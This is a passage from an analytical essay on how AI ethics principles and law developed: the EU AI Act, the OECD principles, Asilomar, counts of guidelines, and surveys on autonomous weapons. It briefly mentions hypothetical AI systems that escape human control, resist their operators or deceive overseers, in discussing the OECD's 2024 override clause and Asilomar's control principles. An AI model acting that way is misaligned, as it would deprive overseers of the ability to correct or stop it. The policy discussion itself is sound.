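The open-ended German surveys by Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović had found little spontaneous demand for fairness or transparency. In a second German study, Kimon Kieslich, Birte Keller and Christopher Starke asked 1,099 people to choose between versions of a tax-fraud detection system that did well on some principles and badly on others, so respondents had to make trade-offs that listing their worries would not require. On the whole, respondents gave the principles about equal weight, though the researchers found groups with quite different preferences.

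The two studies suggest that Germans would approve of fair and explainable systems if asked, but were not demanding them. This fits the "no effect" answer better than the steering claim. The drafters relied on their own assumptions about the public. In December 2018 they wrote that people might hesitate to use AI unless it was demonstrably worthy of trust, but they cited no survey to support this. Floridi warned in a commentary that innovating first and fixing problems later might cause a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. British officials had used the same comparison in 2010 to explain why robotics needed principles that would reassure the public.

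### From the guidelines to the Act

The Commission planned to base its AI law on sorting systems by risk. *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an early response by ethicists in Tagesspiegel Background, supported assessing systems before they could be sold but criticized the division between high and low risk as too coarse, since harmful products could be labeled low-risk. The Act, which came into force in August 2024, kept the idea of risk levels and added prohibitions at the top and disclosure duties that apply whether or not a system is high-risk.

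The five concerns of the 2018 draft had very different fates:

| Concern in the draft | Final guidelines, 2019 | AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying people without consent | Kept as a concern | Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions; other remote identification is high-risk |
| Covert AI systems | Kept, and repeated under transparency | Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI |
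| Scoring of citizens | Kept as a concern | Banned where it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment |
| Autonomous weapons | Kept as a concern | Outside the Act, which excludes military uses |
| Longer-term concerns | A paragraph and a footnote | Nothing on conscious machines; loss of control comes in only through the separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models |

Two of Metzinger's red lines therefore became legal prohibitions, at least in part, although lobbying had kept the words "red lines" out of the voluntary guidelines.

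Most of the Act is not about humanlike machines. Its definition of AI describes a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions, and makes no comparison with human intelligence. The high-risk list is organised by use and, as Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* summarises it, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the justice system. Typical examples are programs that rank job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets a loan, none of which needs a face or a voice. AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts or medical devices, also counts as high-risk.

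Under the AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The oversight rules are meant to ensure that a person can ignore a system's output or stop it with a button, and knows about automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. The concern with automation bias reflects the fear that a tired official will approve whatever appears on the screen, rather than the fear of a robot uprising.

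Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. It applies when someone uses a listed high-risk system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to help make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or rights, they can ask for its main elements and the part the AI played in it. The Parliament added this right during negotiations, as the Commission's 2021 proposal had not included it. The Parliament had called for something similar in its 2017 robotics resolution, and the EU's data protection law had already given people rights over automated decisions. The right grew out of these two measures, neither of which depends on anyone mistaking a machine for a person.

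Article 50 does address that mistake. Its first paragraph requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The reason given in the recitals is the risk of impersonation and deception. The duty is wider than California's bot law because it covers any purpose and isn't limited to online accounts. A telephone assistant like Google's Duplex would have to identify itself. The Commission included the duty in its 2021 proposal, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, so alarm about modern chatbots cannot have produced it. The connection to the experts' passage on covert AI is much clearer.

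The rest of the article has progressively less to do with humanlike machines. People who publish deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, audio or video, must disclose that the content is artificial. This content resembles a person, but no machine poses as one. Providers must mark synthetic output so that other software can detect it. Anyone who uses a system to read people's emotions must tell them so, and here the system analyzes people rather than imitating them. The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical and safety uses.

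The experts had listed attachment among the consequences of confusing humans with machines, but Article 50 deals only with the confusion. A user who knows that a companion chatbot is software can still become attached to it. The Act's bans on manipulative systems and on systems that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty might cover the worst cases, but only where the systems cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

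The duty to disclose has applied since 2 August 2026, with a few extra months to start marking the output of generators that were already on sale. The high-risk rules were due on the same day, but in 2026 the EU agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. The Commission was still consulting on what counts as high-risk in July 2026, according to a filing by BSA, a software industry association. Because of the delay, Europeans gained a legal right to know that they are talking to a machine well before the Act's main protections against discrimination are due to take effect.

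## The OECD principles and the wider body of documents, 2016–2024

While the European Commission's experts were revising their guidelines, a second group was writing principles for governments well beyond Europe. The OECD, through which mostly rich countries coordinate economic policy, had been holding conferences on AI since 2016. In May 2018 its digital policy committee agreed to form an expert group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee approved a draft in March, and ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). An OECD recommendation is not legally binding, but countries that sign one are expected to do their best to follow it.

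The committee asked the experts for principles "to foster trust in and adoption of AI", so their purpose was set before drafting began. The governments that signed the principles wanted people to use AI and saw distrust as an obstacle.

According to the OECD's list of members, most of the group that worked on the principles were civil servants, and the rest included people from Microsoft, IBM, trade unions, universities and privacy groups. The European Commission sent two officials. DeepMind and OpenAI, which both said openly that they were trying to build general AI, each had a member in the group, so the group was almost certainly familiar with the long-term risks of general AI. The 2019 principles don't mention these risks. The European Parliament published its members' amendments with their names attached, but the OECD did not, so we can't tell whether anyone proposed a passage on the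 subject.

When the principles came out, the OECD's secretary-general, Angel Gurría, said that AI was "fuelling anxieties and ethical concerns" (quoted in Public Finance Focus, *AI 'must put people first'*, 2019). He wanted governments to make sure people could trust that their safety and privacy would come first. The expert group used the same phrase about anxieties in the summary of its own paper. Neither passage mentions robots or machines that get out of control.

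### What the five principles say

The 2019 text has five principles for everyone who builds or runs AI, followed by five recommendations to governments on matters such as research funding and training. Ministers revised it in May 2024. The table shows the original principles, as reprinted in a report to the OECD's governing council (OECD, 2024), alongside the main changes.

| Principle in 2019 | What it asked for | Main changes in 2024 |
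|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | AI that benefits people and the planet and reduces inequalities | Names environmental sustainability |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Respect for the rule of law, human rights, privacy, equality and labour rights, with safeguards "such as capacity for human determination" | The safeguard becomes "human agency and oversight" and covers misuse; adds false information spread by AI |
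| Transparency and explainability | People should know when they are dealing with AI, understand its results and be able to challenge them | Developers explain how a system reached its result "where feasible and useful" |
| Robustness, security and safety | Systems should work properly, without unreasonable safety risk, even under foreseeable misuse | Adds ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system |
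| Accountability | Those who build or run a system answer for how it works | Takes over record-keeping and risk management from the safety principle |

The OECD principles list fairness among many rights and values. They cover disclosure and explanation in a single principle, much as the European guidelines cover both in a single requirement. The disclosure clause says that people should be aware of their interactions with AI "including in the workplace", which suggests that the drafters were thinking of software used by managers at least as much as machines that pass for people.

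Forty-two countries signed the OECD principles at the start, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They were the OECD's 36 members at the time and six others, including Brazil and Argentina. The principles reached a wider group within three weeks, when ministers of the G20, a forum of large economies that includes China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, met in Tsukuba, Japan, on 8 and 9 June. The G20 (2019) attached the OECD's text to its statement almost word for word as the G20 AI Principles.

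The ministers wrote that they "support" the five principles but only "take note of" the recommendations to governments, which is much weaker in diplomatic language. They also called the whole annex non-binding. They adopted it "to foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies". The challenges they listed were changes in the labour market, privacy, security, ethical issues, new digital divides and the need for skills.

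Governments with very different publics accepted the same text, which is some evidence that public fear made no difference. When Kelley and colleagues surveyed eight countries the following month, people in India and Brazil were generally more enthusiastic about AI than people in France or the United States. But negotiators who need everyone's consent tend to drop whatever divides them, so a shared text may leave out anxieties that would have appeared in a national one.

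### The override clause of 2024

The 2024 revision is the clearest case so far of an official text gaining a passage on control, and, unusually, the drafters recorded why. In its report to the council, the OECD cited discussions of "humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023. Because of those discussions, it suggested adding a reference to mechanisms for overriding, repairing or decommissioning a system. Ministers adopted the clause the following week.

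The published clause does not mention loss of control. It applies when AI systems "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour", which could describe a faulty braking system as easily as a program that resists its operators. A reader who had only the final text might take it for ordinary product safety. This is a reason for caution about the other documents in this section, since few come with an account of their drafting and officials may have had runaway machines in mind without mentioning them.

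The same revision weakened the duty to explain. The 2019 principle called for information that would let people understand a system's results, subject to context and the state of the art. In 2024 drafters added the words "where feasible and useful" to the part about the data and logic behind a result. The text therefore moved towards control and slightly away from explanation, the opposite of what the steering claim predicts.

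*Evolving with innovation*, a post on the OECD's AI website, gives a different account of the revision. It says the principles address "tangible AI risks" such as cybersecurity, misuse and privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which the organisation handles through studies of possible futures. The post, which gives its writers' own views, is hard to reconcile with the official report's explanation of the override clause. The writers may no longer have considered loss of control hypothetical, or the summit may have persuaded ministers to add a sentence that some of the staff still regarded as precautionary.

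The G20's annex keeps the wording of 2019 and therefore has no such clause.

Governments were worried about dangerous capabilities too. Before the revision, the OECD asked signatories to pick the top five risks of generative AI from a prepared list. Most chose disinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and fewer chose bias and discrimination. Only seven governments answered, so the results are weak evidence about the other thirty-nine.

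### Four counts of the principles

Four teams have counted what documents like these contain, and their figures are the main evidence for the belief that institutions converged on fairness and transparency.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena published the best-known count of principles in AI ethics guidelines in 2019. They searched the web with a protocol adapted from systematic reviews in medicine, found 84 documents, and coded the text by hand into eleven groups of values. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility and the avoidance of harm in 60 each.

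In 2020, Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center sorted the contents of 36 prominent documents into eight themes. They selected these documents rather than searching for every one. Fairness and non-discrimination appeared in all 36 documents. Human control was a separate theme, consisting mostly of calls for a person to review automated decisions.

Thilo Hagendorff compared 22 major guidelines, also in 2020, and recorded which issues each covered. He left out guidelines written specifically for robots, where worries about humanlike machines would be most likely to appear. The largest review, by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues in 2023, covered 200 documents from around the world and sorted them into 17 principles.

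| Count | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Human control | Long-term risk or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | No category; freedom and autonomy, 40% | No category |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 69% | Only "long-term effects", one item under professional responsibility |
| Hagendorff | 22 | About 70% | About 80% | Just over half | Not among the issues counted; discussed as an omission |
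| Corrêa and colleagues | 200 | 82.5% | 75.5% | No category; partly under human-centredness | Recorded whether documents dealt with the short or long term; very few dealt with the long term |

The figures clearly show that fairness and transparency are popular, but they are much less useful for showing what those values displaced. Three of the four teams had no category for loss of control, so a document that devoted a page to it would have been counted under safety, under autonomy or not at all. The researchers built their categories from what they found, so a subject that seldom came up was unlikely to get one. That method is reasonable, but it shows that the subject was rare without measuring how rare.

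Most of the documents addressed safety in the ordinary sense. Corrêa and colleagues found reliability, safety and security in 78% of theirs, slightly more than fairness, and Fjeld and colleagues found safety and security in 81%. Jobin and colleagues included misuse, such as cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, under the avoidance of harm. The more specific idea that people might be unable to stop a system is missing.

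The word "transparency" also covers two demands that need to be separated here, that AI systems be explainable and that people be told when they are dealing with a machine. Jobin and colleagues put both in one category. Fjeld and colleagues separated them and found the first in most of their documents and the second in only a minority. If a fear of lifelike machines had driven the demand for transparency, we would expect the second to be more common.

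### Asilomar, and a White House that gave its reasons

One well-known set of principles did cover long-term risks. It came from a conference for researchers, executives and academics that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The conference kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of those voting accepted. The last five, under the heading "Longer-term issues", include planning against catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and placing strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were among those who signed the principles.

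None of the 23 Asilomar principles mentions bias or discrimination. They do call for the benefits of AI to be widely shared, which is presumably how they could satisfy Fjeld and colleagues' broad fairness theme. They also require an explanation when an autonomous system takes part in a judicial decision.

The Asilomar principles do not fit easily with the view that people associate loss of control with humanlike machines. They mention neither robots nor conscious machines, and the institute told readers on its website at the time that robots were the wrong thing to worry about, since a misaligned system would need only an internet connection, not a body. The people most eager to put control on the agenda were trying to move the discussion away from the Terminator. They also had some success with politicians. In August 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution endorsing all 23 principles,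 a few weeks before the governor signed the state's bot law.

The Obama White House had reached a different conclusion three months before Asilomar. Its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, briefly discussed general AI, meaning a system with abilities as broad as a person's. The report described the possibility of machines escaping human control, noted that this had long been a subject of science fiction, and mentioned recent warnings from influential industry leaders, but said that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

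The White House agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It also argued that the right policies for the near future were almost the same whether or not fears about it were justified, because the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems and fund some longer-term research.

The second argument was a good one in 2016, when regulators could do little about general AI except fund research, but it works less well as a standing rule. Nobody trying to fix the privacy problems of 2016 would invent a test for whether a model deceives its overseers, so the two sets of policies eventually diverge.

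The report set loss of control aside and took up discrimination, including what it called "apparently biased" tools for predicting which defendants would reoffend. This fits the steering claim, but the reasons the report gave were a forecast and an argument about policy. Its reference to science fiction may reflect embarrassment, or it may only explain where readers had met the idea before. Unlike most of the 200 documents that Corrêa and colleagues collected, the report let readers check its reasoning.

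### Discrimination that people could document

The simplest explanation for the documents' attention to fairness is that people had proved AI systems were discriminating. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would commit another crime. Its reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged again within two years. Among those who were not, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk.

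The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for defendants of either race. Each side was right about its own measure. Mathematicians soon showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can be equally accurate for both groups by both measures. The dispute made fairness a research subject in its own right. The formula was also a trade secret, which gave people a reason to demand explanations.

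The other famous study is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed whether a face was male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft and IBM both had people in the OECD's expert group when it began meeting that September.

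Neither case involves a machine that resembles a person. COMPAS produces a score, and the face software analyzes images of people's faces. The dates also fit, since 88% of the documents that Jobin and colleagues found were published after 2016.

Public scandals account well for the attention to fairness, though officials rarely cite them. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI documents that the American federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020, and labelled each paragraph by the problems, remedies and events it mentioned. Forty-one documents mentioned fairness and bias, but only ten cited an event that raises ethical concerns, such as a scandal or a protest, while forty cited events like technical advances or moves by foreign rivals. Schiff found this surprising, given the press coverage of biased facial recognition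 and hiring software. One person did all the labelling, and another might have sorted some passages differently, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The scandals may have had their influence earlier, on the academics and campaigners whom officials consulted.

Documented discrimination also can't explain why long-term risks were left out. A text can cover both.

### Older rules and older lists

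Many of the principles were in force before anyone applied them to AI. The OECD's recommendation opens by citing its own standards on privacy, digital security and consumer protection, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its privacy guidelines, which date from 1980, include principles of openness and accountability. Under them, people should be able to see data about themselves, get reasons if they are refused access, and challenge what they find. A fair part of the 2019 transparency principle applies these provisions to AI systems. Equality law similarly provided a basis for the fairness principle, as the European Parliament's use of the EU Charter showed.

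Drafters' reliance on existing law explains what the documents omit as well as what they include. Existing law had many rules on discrimination and privacy but none on software that its operators can't switch off, because no legislature had needed one. Existing law does not explain everything in the documents, however. No old statute required a machine to say that it was a machine, and product safety law, which is as old as data protection law, might have led drafters to emergency stops much sooner than 2024.

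Medical ethics supplied another ready-made list. Its four principles, from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's 1979 textbook, are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. The European experts' draft adopted them and added a fifth, explicability, meaning that AI should operate transparently. Jobin and colleagues also used the medical terms for several of their categories, so some of the resemblance between AI ethics and medical ethics comes from their choice of labels.

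Every document that copies the four principles of medical ethics includes justice. The principles don't cover runaway machines, because that problem doesn't arise between doctors and patients. They are a poor explanation for why transparency is the most common value in two of the four counts. Doctors have a duty to inform patients, but transparency is not one of the four principles.

### Doubt about general AI

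When the first principles were being written, most experts thought general AI was a long way off. The White House relied on these experts, as did Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The study's first panel reported in September 2016 that, contrary to the more fantastic predictions in the popular press, it saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humanity.

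Hagendorff defended the 22 guidelines in a similar way. He thought they were seriously at fault for neglecting the political abuse of AI and its hidden social and environmental harms, but he excused them for hardly discussing a malevolent general AI, because the technology was speculative. He conceded that much of the AI community considered such dangers likely, and suggested that the guidelines came from practical people with no research interest in that subject.

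That concession is important because the experts were less unanimous than the documents imply. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 10% chance that this would happen within nine. "Decades away" is a fair summary of the middle of that range. But the median respondent also put the probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, and regulators of aviation or nuclear power would not usually set aside a 5% chance of catastrophe.

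Expert doubt could explain the timing of the OECD's revision, though. Governments added the override clause soon after scientists and company heads began warning publicly about loss of control, whereas the films hadn't changed. But public worry about AI rose in the same period, so the dates alone can't separate the influence of experts from that of voters, and the official report mentions only the summit.

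Thinking a risk remote would be enough to make a drafter leave it out without comment, as the OECD did in 2019. It doesn't explain why Floridi compared people who worry about the risk with believers in Godzilla. Embarrassment about science fiction might explain that mockery.

### Copying

The counts treat each document as independent, but many of the drafters had read each other's work. The G20 principles use the OECD's text, and Fjeld and colleagues included both among their 36 documents. The centre where they worked had two members in the OECD's expert group. They also found that later documents tended to cover all eight themes, as we would expect if drafters began by reading the earlier documents.

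Governments acknowledge borrowing from the OECD. The OECD's 2024 report says that Britain's and Israel's principles reflect the OECD principles, and that Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye built national strategies or frameworks on them. The EU took its legal definition of an AI system from the OECD, so the AI Act's omission of human intelligence originated with the OECD. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges*, notes that countries and organisations published their documents at about the same time and learned from each other.

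Copying explains why the lists look alike and why topics left out in 2018 tended to stay out, so these patterns are weaker evidence for every other explanation, including the steering claim. If a few early texts set the pattern, only a handful of decisions by a few hundred people need explaining, even though there are 84 or 200 documents. Copying doesn't explain why fairness was chosen for those early texts, or why nearly everyone copied them rather than Asilomar, which was earlier than most of them and better known than many.

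### Economic aims

Part of the answer may be that Asilomar's last five principles did not help a government that wanted its companies to sell more AI. Schiff found that 59 of the 63 American documents discussed innovation and 57 discussed ethics, but innovation was the main frame in 40, ethics in 12 and rivalry with other countries in 4. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits. Fairness, human rights, inequality, vulnerable groups and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16% of the problems mentioned.

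He also found that the documents often value ethics as a means to something else. Several promise to build public trust so that people will accept the technology. Similarly, one of the OECD recommendation's stated aims is to turn trustworthiness into "a competitive parameter in the global marketplace".

Ulnicane reached a compatible result from 49 policy documents published in the EU and the United States between 2016 and 2018, leaving ethics guidelines to other studies. The documents present AI as a source of growth and as a solution to problems such as disease and climate change, usually side by side, with almost no discussion of whether the two aims might conflict. Most treat regulation as a possible threat to competitiveness. The main exception is the European Commission, which presented its ethical and legal framework as something that would set Europe apart from its competitors. The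 dominant fear in these documents, if there is one, is of falling behind other countries. The Commission warned in 2018 that European industry "cannot miss the train".

Economic aims explain why so many documents include fairness and transparency and why so few discuss them in detail. A promise of fair and understandable AI reassures customers without stopping anyone from selling it, while a warning that the product might escape control does not reassure them. Economic aims also help explain why industry lobbying in the European case removed the term "red lines" but left the values in place.

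Schiff also suggests that officials favoured ethical problems that seemed to have technical fixes, and avoided remedies that American politics would not accept, such as large reforms of the welfare state. Hagendorff had already found that the most common values in the 22 guidelines he reviewed were those that engineers could turn into mathematics. Engineers could test a program for unequal error rates, but in 2018 there was no accepted test for whether a system would remain under control. The lack of a test might equally have been a reason to fund research into one.

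This explanation is the hardest to separate from public fear, because the business case for building trust assumes that the public lacks it. Judging by the American evidence, officials didn't examine that assumption very closely. Only 13 of Schiff's 63 documents mention public opinion as something to consider, few give any figures, and the warnings of Hawking and Musk hardly appear. Where the documents do say what might put people off, they cite concerns other than robots. In August 2020, for example, the Commerce Department wrote that society might be slower to accept AI because of suspicions that a system was "biased or unfair".

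## Military principles and the campaign against "killer robots", 2012–2026

Most of the documents in those counts deal with civilian life, and the AI Act excludes military uses. Diplomats and defence ministries wrote separate texts on AI in weapons while campaigners were warning about killer robots. If fear of the Terminator pushed officials away from the subject of control, we would expect to see it most in these texts.

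### A campaign with a frightening name

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, based in New York, published the report *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*. The following April it led a coalition that launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. *Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London*, by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons, reports that about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met the day before. At the launch, a life-size talking robot stood outside Parliament beside a Nobel peace laureate and Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics who had spoken alongside Winfield at the research council's panel in 2009. Conor Fortune's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign* (2013) compares the scene to a science fiction film.

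The campaign wanted a treaty and national laws to ban weapons that would select and attack targets without human intervention, as Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch* records. That definition doesn't depend on a weapon's appearance, so it could cover a missile or a bird-sized drone. At the launch, Human Rights Watch (2013) described "killer robots" as a name people sometimes used for these weapons, and its arms director, Steve Goose, asked for a human to always be "in-the-loop". The phrase "Terminator-style" came from the news agency AFP, in *Rights group launches campaign to ban 'killer robots'* (2013).

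The campaigners did refer to the films, though. In 2014 their coordinator, Mary Wareham, published posts titled "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots". *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (Carpenter 2016), a study of the campaign that draws on interviews with its leading advocates, cites both posts. By 2017 the imagery had changed. That November the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the Asilomar principles, showed diplomats in Geneva *Slaughterbots*, a short film about killer drones that fit in the palm of a hand.

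Critics used the campaign's name against it. Gregory McNeal wrote in *Forbes* that Human Rights Watch relied on "scare tactics" to simplify complex questions, according to a post by Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter thought this was one of the more specious criticisms of the campaign. But it gave any government that wanted to avoid the subject a respectable excuse, which is how fear of robots works according to the steering claim. Still, in November 2013, seven months after the campaign's launch, the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva.

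### Measuring the public conscience

Campaigners and academics had a legal reason to find out what the public feared, whereas in most of the earlier cases officials had guessed. The Martens clause, included in treaties on the laws of war since 1899, holds that people keep the protection of the "dictates of the public conscience" even where no treaty covers a practice. Human Rights Watch cited the clause against autonomous weapons, which made public opinion part of a legal argument.

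In *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (2013), Carpenter tested the claim with a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, carried out between 10 and 12 May 2013. Respondents were told that people pilot drones remotely, but that several nations were developing robotic weapons that could make their own targeting and firing decisions. About 55% opposed the trend towards using such weapons in war, 26% favoured it and 18% were unsure. A campaign for a global ban was supported by 53% and opposed by 19%.

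Carpenter wrote in openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* that the far left and the far right opposed fully autonomous weapons most strongly. Carpenter's *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (2013) found that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. A sample of 1,000 contains few serving soldiers, so this last finding is only tentative evidence against the view that the opposition comes from people who learned about weapons from films.

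Carpenter also varied the wording of the opinion question to test whether the campaign's name accounted for people's answers. Some respondents read about "robotic weapons" and others about "lethal robots". This is a weak test because both phrases bring robots to mind.

She and her university colleague Kevin Young ran a better survey, which they published in 2018 and summarised for the political science website Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several that featured killer robots. Half answered before giving their views on autonomous weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half afterwards. Young and Carpenter also varied whether the survey called the weapons killer robots. Neither the reminder nor the name significantly changed the views of the sample as a whole.

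Only devoted viewers of science fiction opposed the weapons more than other people did, and their opposition was stronger still if they had just been thinking about films. Young and Carpenter concluded that Americans' opposition comes mainly from legitimate worries about the weapons themselves. When respondents explained their answers in their own words, few mentioned science fiction, and the same was true in the British survey by Cave and colleagues.

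The experiment measures the effect of reminding people about films that most of them have known for years. That effect could be close to zero even if the films had shaped their views long before, so the experiment can't show what Americans would think if *The Terminator* had never been made. The result for devoted viewers is also uncertain, because people who choose to watch science fiction may differ from others in many ways. Still, on this evidence, the word that critics accused the campaign of using to frighten people had almost no such effect on those who were not already opposed.

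However, Millar and Moon (2015) warned in *How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* that poll questions about particular uses of robots can distort the answers by prompting people to think of the machine as a person or by stirring up moral emotions. They preferred general questions for finding out whether the public considers such weapons acceptable in principle.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist then at the University of Pennsylvania, took almost the opposite view, that general questions capture only a first reaction. For a 2016 article, he asked some respondents a version of Carpenter's question without any context. Of these, 48% opposed autonomous weapons and 38% supported them, according to Duck of Minerva's *How not to measure the public conscience* (2016), in which Carpenter criticised his study. Support was higher among respondents who read that other countries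 or armed groups were developing the weapons, and among those who read that the weapons would protect American troops.

She argued that Horowitz had tested only circumstances that favour the weapons, and that opposition would presumably have risen if he had told people about robots that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She compared his method to asking people about torture after telling them it will stop a ticking bomb, which measures how far they will depart from a moral belief under pressure rather than the belief itself. In *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons*, Horowitz (2016) replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He said he had left out the unfavourable contexts because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons, and he wanted to know how firm that opposition was. He added that people who dislike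 all weapons would oppose autonomous ones too, whatever they think about autonomy.

They disagreed less than the titles suggest, since each accepted that Americans leaned against the weapons and that context could change their minds. Horowitz's result matters to the steering claim because the pressures that changed people's minds were foreign rivals and the lives of soldiers, which governments invoke all the time. In a later lecture, which The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reported, he said that moral qualms go away once people hear that adversaries already have the technology. A defence ministry could therefore win public consent by convincing people that an enemy will soon have such weapons, without making the weapons seem less frightening.

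However, that result may not hold more widely. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the Peace Research Center Prague's online summary of a cross-national experiment, notes that earlier experiments used almost only American respondents and often described the targets as terrorists, which may have inflated approval.

### The same poll, and governments that ignored it

The campaign commissioned surveys from the polling company Ipsos. In January 2017, 56% of people across 23 countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use* reported 61% opposed and 22% in support in December 2018. A third survey, Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons*, reached 20,505 adults in 28 countries between November 2020 and January 2021. Overall opposition had barely changed, according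 to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021), though it ranged from 54% of people under 36 to 68% of those between 50 and 64. The older group included people who saw *The Terminator* as teenagers in 1984, so the film may have contributed to their opposition, but older people could have other reasons for caution.

The organisation that paid for these polls wanted a ban, but the question was fairer than one might expect. Ipsos described weapons that could choose and attack targets without human intervention, contrasted them with drones, and used the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without mentioning killer robots. In both of the later surveys, 66% of opponents gave the moral reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. More than half of opponents worried that nobody would be accountable. In the last survey, 42% of opponents mentioned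 technical failures and 24% thought the weapons would be illegal.

Respondents chose these reasons from a fixed list that did not include a machine uprising, so people who feared one would have had to choose something else. But the most popular answer was an objection to letting a machine make the decision at all, which could apply even to a machine that worked perfectly and always obeyed.

Human Rights Watch (2019) listed the results by country, along with the positions that governments had taken in Geneva in November 2018, a month before the fieldwork:

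| Country | Opposed, December 2018 | Change since January 2017 | Government's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% | Up 12 points | Would not support negotiating a treaty |
| Russia | 59% | Down 10 points | Blocked the start of negotiations |
| United States | 52% | Up 7 points | Would not support negotiating a treaty |
| Brazil | 46% | Down 6 points | Proposed urgent negotiations, with Austria and Chile |
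| Israel | 41% | Not polled in 2017 | Would not support negotiating a treaty |

South Koreans were among the most opposed to the weapons, yet their government refused to negotiate a treaty. Brazil's government was pressing for one, although fewer than half of Brazilians opposed the weapons. Five countries are too few for a proper test, and Ipsos used online panels of 500 to 1,000 people in each. Opposition in China rose by 24 points in under two years, which looks more like noise, or the effect of a slightly revised question, than a real change in opinion. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that governments were following public opinion. The pattern is the same in Europe. In October 2019 YouGov asked people in ten European countries whether their government should work towards an international ban, and nearly three in four agreed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Europe poll supports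 killer robots ban* (2019), none of the ten governments was then working for a new treaty.

(The most sweeping claim about world opinion rests on the thinnest evidence. Robohub's *Global majority want autonomous weapons banned* describes a survey of just over 1,000 volunteers from 54 countries, and its organisers acknowledged that the sample was not representative.)

The most recent evidence suggests that the public is less uniformly hostile to autonomous weapons than it might appear. In January 2026 Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, for Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), *Beyond Killer Robots*. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses ranged from studying satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.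 People in every country liked this last use least, but Britain was the only country where its average rating, 3.89, fell below the midpoint of 4. (The paper also mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) Jungherr and his colleagues note that they described a defensive system, and that an offensive one would probably have been rated lower.

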